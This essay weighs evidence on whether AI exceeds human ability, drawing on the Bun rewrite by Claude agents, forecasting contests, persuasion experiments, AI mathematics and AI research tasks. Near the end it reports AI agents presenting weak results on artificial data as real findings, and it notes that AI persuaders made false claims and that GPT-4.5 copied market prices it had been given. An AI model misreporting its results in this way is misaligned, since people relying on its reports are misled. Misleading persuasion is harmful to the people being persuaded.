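Bun, a tool for running JavaScript software, was written in a language called Zig. Many of its crashes came from mistakes in handling memory that another language, Rust, detects before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had copies of Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. He used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, with about 64 copies running at the busiest times. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

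Sumner first spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. When Sumner scaled this up, the copies began undoing one another's unsaved work, and he had to forbid the commands that caused it.

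The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* recounts that the translation took about two days, after which nothing would compile. Claude needed another 12 hours to fix some 1,600 errors. The next step was to pass Bun's own tests, which make more than a million separate checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version unchanged. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23, and later to zero.

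The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed that the new version was in real use by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his computer.

Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours. Sixty-four copies running day and night for 11 days would work 16,896 hours, and fewer were running for some of that time. If his guess is right, an agent did at least about a third as much work per hour as an engineer. At that minimum rate, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would match about 45,000 engineers instead of 126,000. The computation would have cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $55,000 for each year of an engineer's work.

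Few jobs suit agents as well as this one, because the old program defined what the new one should do, and the compiler and tests caught most mistakes soon after a copy made them. Even so, 19 known faults got through, most of them in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and changing their instructions.

The number of copies was also not the only reason the translation succeeded. Sumner tried it because he wanted to test a new model, and at first he didn't expect it to work. He does not report trying the same method with an older model, so we don't know whether 64 copies of a weaker model would have taken a little longer or never finished.

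### Knowledge that no one person holds

Smith's second route applies to skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how the company does it, because the skill consists of a vast number of small tricks spread among its employees, some of whom don't realise what they are doing right.

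In Smith's example, a rare-earth refiner would give its staff glasses and gloves that record their work, and an AI system would combine the recordings with readings from the refiner's sensors. No person, however clever, could watch everyone at once, so the job requires attention and memory more than brilliance. But Zeiss's rivals cannot record Zeiss's employees, so they would have to rediscover Zeiss's techniques by experiment.

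The third route relies on what Smith calls "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for anyone to explain. His main example is language, where researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human conversation and made little progress. AI systems now converse fluently, although nobody fully understands how. Smith wonders whether economies, turbulent air and the hot gases in fusion experiments also follow such laws. They may instead be chaotic, in which case tiny measurement errors would grow until they ruined any long-range prediction.

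Smith thinks this route also does not require AI to be cleverer than a person, because it relies on a computer's memory and capacity for data. Whether that is right depends partly on what "cleverer" means. If an AI system could control a fusion experiment that no team of people could, its ability at that task would be far above the human level, whatever the source of the advantage. Cloud laws would then be a reason to care about how high AI ability can go. Copying an engineer or pooling a factory's tricks is different, because people can already do each piece of the work.

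## Forecasting as a test of the human limit

Anyone can check who best forecast an election or next month's inflation rate once the result is known. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at such forecasting, and researchers have since run several contests between AI and human forecasters. By late 2026, the best AI systems had roughly matched the best human forecasters. It is harder to tell whether both are close to the highest possible accuracy, because a contest only compares forecasters with one another.

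### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and the *Brier score* measures how far a probability was from what happened:

`Brier score = (p − o)²`

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always right scores 0.

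Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time, like heads on the biased coin, and nobody can learn anything more about any one of them. A forecaster who gives each event the probability p will score, on average,

`0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²`

The last term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when p is 0.7. The 0.21 is the irreducible error, because it stays the same whatever the forecast. A lucky forecaster can score below 0.21 for a while, but no forecaster, however able, can expect to average less.

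More information lowers the floor. Suppose an analyst discovers that half of these events happen 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, which still averages 70%. The floors for the two halves are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, which average about 0.15. The events are the same, but anyone who can tell the two halves apart can score about 0.15 instead of 0.21. How much error is irreducible therefore depends on what information a forecaster could have.

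### How ForecastBench compares people with machines

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known contest, ForecastBench. Every two weeks, it publishes 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, so the answers can't be in any AI model's training data (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

Half of the questions are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are *market questions*, which come from sites where people bet on events or forecast them. An example is whether anyone will set foot on Mars by 2030. The benchmark averages accuracy on the two halves with equal weight.

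Forecasters who enter at different times answer different questions, and some rounds are harder than others. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score for difficulty. It measures the difficulty of a market question by the Brier score of the market's price. After this adjustment, a forecaster who averages 0.10 where the market averages 0.12 does better than one who averages 0.05 where the market averages 0.04. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from all forecasters' results.

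The human standard comes from superforecasters, the unusually accurate forecasters Tetlock's research identified. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters made forecasts only once, on 21 July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have since been settled. Together, those 57 questions count as much toward the superforecasters' overall score as 521 results on dataset questions.

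GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released seven months later, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues therefore had to compare the two through other models, as one might compare chess players who have never met by their results against shared opponents.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025, the best AI score was GPT-4.5's 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Someone who always says 50% would score 0.25. The superforecasters closed 68% of the gap between that score and a perfect 0, and GPT-4.5 closed 60%. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

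They also found that GPT-4.5 could take a shortcut, because ForecastBench had included recent market prices in its instructions. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price it had been given. Copying a good market produces good forecasts, but their accuracy comes from the traders, not the model.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 by January 2026. Two systems shared second place. One was from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had its model search the web, make eight forecasts and average them. The other was from the firm Cassi, which broke each question into smaller ones, searched for news, and combined forecasts from several models. When Cassi's forecast differed greatly from the market price, a model reviewed the forecast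 and could change it. This review alone improved the score by nearly 0.01, half the original gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that it no longer found a statistically significant difference between the best AI systems and the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters. On an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them.

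The evidence for parity is limited, because the data are compatible with equal accuracy but also with a modest lead for either side. For Cassi, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute warned that its comparison grows less reliable as the human forecasts age, and said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

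### A baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the announcement a week later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but several of its objections are sound.

Its main complaint is that AI systems improve every month while the human score doesn't change. The superforecasters also worked largely alone in 2024, with little chance to revise their forecasts. Good Judgment says they normally discuss questions and update as news arrives, and that teams consistently did better than individuals in randomised trials. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams, so ForecastBench hasn't tested the strongest form of that prediction.

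A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post had raised the opposite objection, that a single model was competing against a crowd. The human score is a group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of the members' own forecasts. The objection was fair for GPT-4.5, but Cassi's system also combines several models.

Good Judgment also criticises ForecastBench's questions. It says clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, whereas ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. A system could match the superforecasters on questions about football and temperature records and still be worse than they are at judging whether a ceasefire will hold.

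For better evidence, Good Judgment points to a *Financial Times* test of forecasts about American interest rates. Good Judgment reports that the AI system did as well as the market but no better and, according to the system's own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI briefly fell below 90%. One correct forecast is weak evidence, however. A forecaster who says 92% and is right receives a penalty of only 0.0064, so a single wrong forecast of 100%, which carries a penalty of 1, would wipe out the advantage from about 150 correct ones.

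A new group of superforecasters could settle some of this. The Forecasting Research Institute planned another round for autumn 2026 but appears to have published no results by early December. Good Judgment expects little from it if the forecasters again work alone on the same kinds of question.

### What the market already knew

Copying also makes it unclear how much the leading systems add to the market prices available to them. Dominus compared 527 entrants with the market and found that 442 were clearly less accurate. In that many comparisons, a few entrants will look better than the market by luck, and after allowing for this, none was reliably more accurate.

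This test used ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare forecasts with the price on the day of the deadline. That made it harder than the test Dominus describes, a comparison with the price given to entrants, which was ten days old by then. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084 (lower is better). Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better than the older price. The other 69 did better, though some of them may have been lucky.

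Models forecast much better when they see the market price. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same market questions with and without the price, and now reports results on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would score 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made the forecasts less accurate.

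Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the market. Tested separately, both beat it, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers separate tests fair because others had already singled out these two. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi, which the institute had named because it topped the same leaderboard.

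On their 57 settled market questions, the superforecasters had an error score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market, although they too had seen the earlier prices. If that lead is real, the market price was not the most accurate forecast possible, and people with only public information could apparently reduce its error by about a sixth.

Betting profits also suggest that market prices could be more accurate. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting firm, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander attributes such gains partly to speed. A person might need hours to find and research one mispriced bet, while an AI system can check hundreds of markets a week. The developer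 told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat because his system had already taken the easy money. Some gamblers also win large sums by luck, so one person's profits are weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

### Professional forecasters at Metaculus

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids two of these problems, because its human forecasts are recent and hidden from the AI systems, or bots. Ten of its Pro Forecasters, people with strong records on the site, answer some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus combines the ten Pros' forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and does the same for the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

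| Tournament | Bots' score against the Pros | Were the Pros clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no clear progress through the first four tournaments and then almost caught up with the Pros. In spring 2026, the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. Metaculus put the plausible range for the bots' true score at −4.87 to 2.37, which includes a small lead for either side. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the improvement since spring was also too small to distinguish from luck.

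Individual Pros were still ahead of individual bots. When everyone competed separately, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six, including the first four, in summer. The bots therefore needed to pool their forecasts to match the Pros' pooled forecasts.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. On 5 September 2026, a bot won it for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likewise compares these tournaments to exhibition matches, although it describes AI as close to skilled human forecasters.

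A man in Texas spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on the winning bot, which beat the bots of four firms that had together raised more than $15 million. This may be because forecasting needs only fairly simple calculations, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, so extra effort gains little. It could also be because nearly all the skill lies in the commercial models that everyone uses, or because the winner was lucky.

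### Why a draw fits both views

AI should catch up with people whether they are near the ceiling on forecasting accuracy or far below it. It should then stop improving if they are near the ceiling, or overtake them if the ceiling is much higher. Equal scores are therefore consistent with both views.

The superforecasters' score of 0.081 doesn't help to choose between these views, because nobody knows how much of that error is irreducible. Suppose AI systems matched the superforecasters and kept improving by 0.016 a year. If the lowest achievable score on such questions were 0.075, they would reach it in under five months. If it were 0.04, they could keep improving for more than two and a half years and halve the superforecasters' error.

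Astral Codex Ten regards forecasting as a good test for this reason. In July 2026, it predicted that we would have a fairly good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. It argues that if AI levels off at the level of the best human forecasters, the human level may be special, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too. If AI keeps improving, we should expect it to surpass people at other skills. Either result would be weak evidence about those skills, because election forecasts have an irreducible error that has no counterpart in, say, mathematical proof.

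A clear AI lead over the best human teams would be the most direct evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. The teams would need the same evidence as the AI system, simple tools, and time to work together. A small lead would be hard to detect. With 99 questions in spring, Metaculus could measure the difference only to within about 3.6 points either way. This uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so measuring to within one point would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 tournaments of that size. A lead that takes years of tournaments to establish might not count as "meaningful".

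A plateau is harder to interpret, because AI might stop improving for reasons unrelated to the limits of what anyone can know. Developers might run short of money, or every system might depend on the same news sites and market prices. The case for a real limit would be stronger if systems using very different models and sources all levelled off at the same score as the best human teams.

It would also matter whether those systems agreed with one another. For any two forecasters, the Brier score of their average forecast is

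`score of average = average of scores − (p₁ − p₂)² / 4`

If one forecaster says 80%, the other says 60%, and the event happens, they score 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. This gain depends only on how far apart the two forecasts are, so it would be the same if the event had not happened. Two equally accurate forecasters who often differ by 20 percentage points therefore cannot both be at the ceiling, because averaging their forecasts would beat them both.

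By this test, even the best single bots had not reached the ceiling. In the spring tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse because they included too many poor forecasters.

Agreement between AI and human forecasts is weaker evidence about the human limit than disagreement is. When Alexander asked two companies' AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, they estimated 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. All three may have been close to the best possible forecast, or they may all have relied on the same discouraging history of research on colds and missed the same clue.

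AI forecasters also have fixable faults. Telling the Future reports that they cannot read some web pages that people can, sometimes misapply probability, and can be overconfident in their reasoning. Developers can probably give them access to more pages fairly soon, which suggests that even these models could score higher, though it is unknown how much higher.

AI also matches the best human forecasters on only some kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI now equals or beats them on standard questions, but that experts still thought it worse than top superforecasters at conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. There is little evidence about how well AI forecasts events decades away or the progress of AI itself.

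### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Skill at forecasting can also mean predicting further ahead. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Nobody knows how far ahead political events can be predicted, but scientists can estimate the limit for weather because they know the equations that govern the atmosphere.

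The limit comes from chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny differences. In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer weather simulation from a printout that had rounded one value from 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. Real measurements of the atmosphere are much less precise than that, so even a perfect model would start from slightly wrong conditions.

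If errors double every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for

`t = d × log₂(E / e)`

days, where e is the error at the start and E is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. Halving the starting error adds only *d* days. If errors double every day and a half, measurements ten times as accurate would add about five days.

This formula sets no limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast with good enough measurements, but it doesn't account for how quickly the smallest errors grow. Errors in the position of a single cloud, for example, grow much faster than large ones. Once measurements are good enough for these small errors to matter, each further improvement extends the forecast by less. If the first halving of the error added a day and a half, and each later halving added half as much as the one before, no number of halvings could add more than three days in total.

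In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used two detailed models of the global atmosphere to estimate the limit. At the time, useful forecasts of day-to-day weather reached about ten days ahead. Reducing the error in the starting conditions to a tenth of its size would extend that by as much as five days, for a limit of about two weeks. They concluded that a limit like this would remain even with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect measurements.

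Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged this estimate in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind program that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For dates throughout 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and slightly altered the starting conditions to reduce the error. Repeating this many times cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days.

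Vonich and Hakim tested whether GraphCast could produce accurate long forecasts from *some* starting conditions close to the measured ones. They used the later weather to correct the starting conditions, much as an analyst who already knows an election result can find a way of weighting the polls that would have predicted it. The result therefore doesn't mean that anyone could have forecast the weather a month ahead in 2020.

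Those conditions may not have been closer to the true state of the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to a different program, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21%. This suggests that some of the changes corrected mistakes in the measurements, while many only compensated for faults in GraphCast. GraphCast also divides the world into squares about 28 kilometres across, which are too large to show individual clouds. It may leave out the small, fast-growing errors that are supposed to cause the limit.

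The two-week estimate is therefore less certain than it was, but only for a forecaster who knows the starting conditions far better than anyone does now. Meteorologists can't use Vonich and Hakim's method to forecast next month's weather, because nobody can calculate the necessary corrections until next month.

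## Persuasion, mathematics and research as tests of the human limit

The forecasting contests came close to a draw, which is weak evidence about the ceiling. A clear win for AI is stronger evidence, because if an AI system outscores the best people under the same conditions, the headroom above them must be at least as large as its lead. AI now has clear wins in persuasion by text, some kinds of mathematics and parts of AI research.

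### Champions and canvassers against chatbots

The UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the most demanding test of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. Other participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the table gives the change in agreement compared with that group, in points.

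| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

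The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and earned more the closer they came to matching the AI's persuasiveness. The AI still moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with about 8 for the debaters. But how far AI can exceed human ability should be measured against the best person rather than the average debater. After allowing for luck, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive individual moved opinion by 9.9 points, 4.0 less than the AI in the same analysis.

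Most of the AI's lead over human persuaders faded with time. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that wants lasting changes of mind would therefore gain about 1.5 points by using AI instead of human persuaders, at least from a single conversation.

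### Why the chatbots won

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways to close the gap. First, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they used more facts but were not clearly more persuasive, and the AI kept a lead of 4.1 points.

The AI had been writing 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

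The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across all human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

Going from 12 claims to 37, about three times as many, came with 4.2 extra points. As a rough guess, if each further tripling added the same, the next 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. At the AI's usual number of words per claim, that would be nearly 6,000 words, which would take a typical adult about 25 minutes to read, but the conversation lasts only 14 minutes. The reader's time would therefore soon limit the gains from adding claims. A more able persuader might choose better arguments instead, but the experiments don't show how much that could achieve.

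These results are also weak evidence on whether AI is still getting more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newer models, consistently did best, which fits continued improvement, but a few models from different companies cannot establish a trend. The setting also favoured AI. Participants were paid strangers communicating by text, and a doctor or a friend might be more persuasive than any of the experts.

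### Whether giving to charity is against the giver's interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers persuading people to act against their own interest, so changes of opinion don't test it. The fourth experiment comes closer, because each participant could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

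Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the two effects is more certain.

But the prediction, as worded, has not failed, because people often give to charity of their own accord, and someone who learns what a donation can do may be acting on their own values with better information. A gift won through false claims would be a better test. So would a gift the giver could not afford, since no participant risked more than a pound.

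The reasoning behind the prediction looks weaker, though, because Narayanan and Kapoor thought trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion, and in text conversations they were not. Coached champions matched the AI when it couldn't write faster than they did, which suggests that its advantage came from speed rather than skill at choosing arguments. Speed still matters in practice, because the persuasive chatbots people encounter will be able to write that fast.

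### Problems with answers and problems without

In mathematics, an AI system's score depends greatly on whether anyone already knows the answers. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its flagship model, that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. The same model scored 3% on a test of problems with no known answers, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026).

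The second test uses conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a public list of them, chose 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult. A solution to any of the 68 would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The AI gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, so that a computer can check it. GPT-6 Astra settled two, for a score of 3%.

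Neither score measures how AI compares with mathematicians. The model scored 98% on Tier 4, so that test is too easy to show how much better the model could do. The Erdős test includes only problems that people had not solved, so the human score started at zero and settling even two problems exceeded it.

By 29 October, the number solved had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the test. That count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so it is not the score of one model. Many of the 17 came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. A quarter of the problems were solved within three months, probably both because AI was still improving quickly and because more people were spending more money on the problems.

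### The Jacobian conjecture

One result from July is easy to explain and easy to check. A *polynomial map* takes a list of numbers and produces another by adding, subtracting and multiplying. For example,

`(x, y) → (x, y + x²)`

turns (2, 1) into (2, 5). Another polynomial map, (x, y) → (x, y − x²), turns it back. The *Jacobian determinant* of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point, with a minus sign if it also flips the region over. In this example it is 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a 1939 paper by O.-H. Keller, holds that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the first.

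On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with help from Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with Isabelle, a proof-checking program similar to Lean, and confirmed that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere and that it sends three different points to the same place. The map can't be reversed, because there is no way to tell from that place which of the three points it came from.

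The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions. It is also false in all higher dimensions, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case remains open. As Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* points out, the whole function fits into one social media post, which made it easy for other mathematicians to verify. Nobody found this short counterexample for 87 years, so at least on this problem, people could have searched much better.

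### Hundreds of proofs

AI has produced several such results in 2026. In May, OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane, and in August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Successes alone are a poor measure of ability, however. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems and failed, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that it did not disclose how many.

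In its next release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that they came from a test of about 4,000 problems, or one published group for roughly every 11 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

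Mathematicians have verified only part of this. Techno-Science reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, revised 14 others, and had Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Even if half the unverified results were wrong, more than 250 groups would remain.

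When a computer checks a Lean proof, it confirms that the code proves the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians cared about. The accompanying paper may also contain a different argument from the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found this mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. Hansen still thinks that the code solves the problem.

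On 26 October, OpenAI claimed another result of this size, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces, has a consistent mathematical foundation. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean version expressed the right statement, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The second half of the official problem, the "mass gap", remains open.

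The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of that problem, told Mint that the proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If so, the problem needed more people of Balaban's ability rather than someone cleverer, and an AI system that solves it need not exceed the best human level. Mathematicians had also been getting close to a solution to Navier–Stokes. More people might also have found the Jacobian counterexample, although nobody can say how many would have had to search for it.

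These successes therefore show that AI can solve many more hard problems in a year than mathematicians can. They are weaker evidence that it can solve harder problems. No one has given a group of leading mathematicians and an AI system the same open problems and the same amount of time.

A more general reason to expect plenty of headroom in mathematics is that some short theorems have only proofs that are too long for anyone to find or write down. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide whether any given statement has a proof. If a formula could give a maximum length for a theorem's shortest proof based on the length of the theorem, a program could decide this by trying every proof up to that length, so no such formula exists. There is room for a much better mathematician between the theorems people have proved and those whose proofs are too long, though we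 don't know how many of the theorems in between are interesting.

Mathematicians also want to know why something is true. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown thought the paper might help the field after serious rewriting. In this case at least, the AI was clearly worse than a good mathematician at explaining a proof.

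### Faster code and rejected papers

Results in AI research are even more uneven. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

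If the original code took 100 minutes, the researcher's version would take 25 and Claude's about two. So people working for a day fall far short of the best possible performance on this task. Further improvement could save less than two minutes per run, though that would still matter to someone who runs the code thousands of times.

Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't mean that a real model could be trained 52 times as fast. The human figure is what a skilled person achieves in a working day, and a team with a month might get much further. The 52-fold speedup is therefore a better measure of AI's progress since May 2025 than of its lead over the best people.

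Another Anthropic experiment had a known ceiling. The task was to train a strong model using a weaker one as its supervisor. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. Claude agents reached 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

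A study without a fixed score had very different results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

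They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original researchers. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished early, with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

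Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also spent months on the same questions and might have preferred their own approach. No human newcomers got the same six days, so the study shows that the agents fell short of good published research, but not how they compare with people working under the same limits. Both sides also have a stake in the result. Anthropic sells Claude, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, have argued publicly that AI is a normal technology. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models, which may do better.

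### Whether cheap checking explains the differences

A limit near the human level could stop AI from doing much better than people, but it can't explain why Kirgis and colleagues' agents did much worse. Something else must have held them back, possibly the resources needed to find out whether an answer is good.

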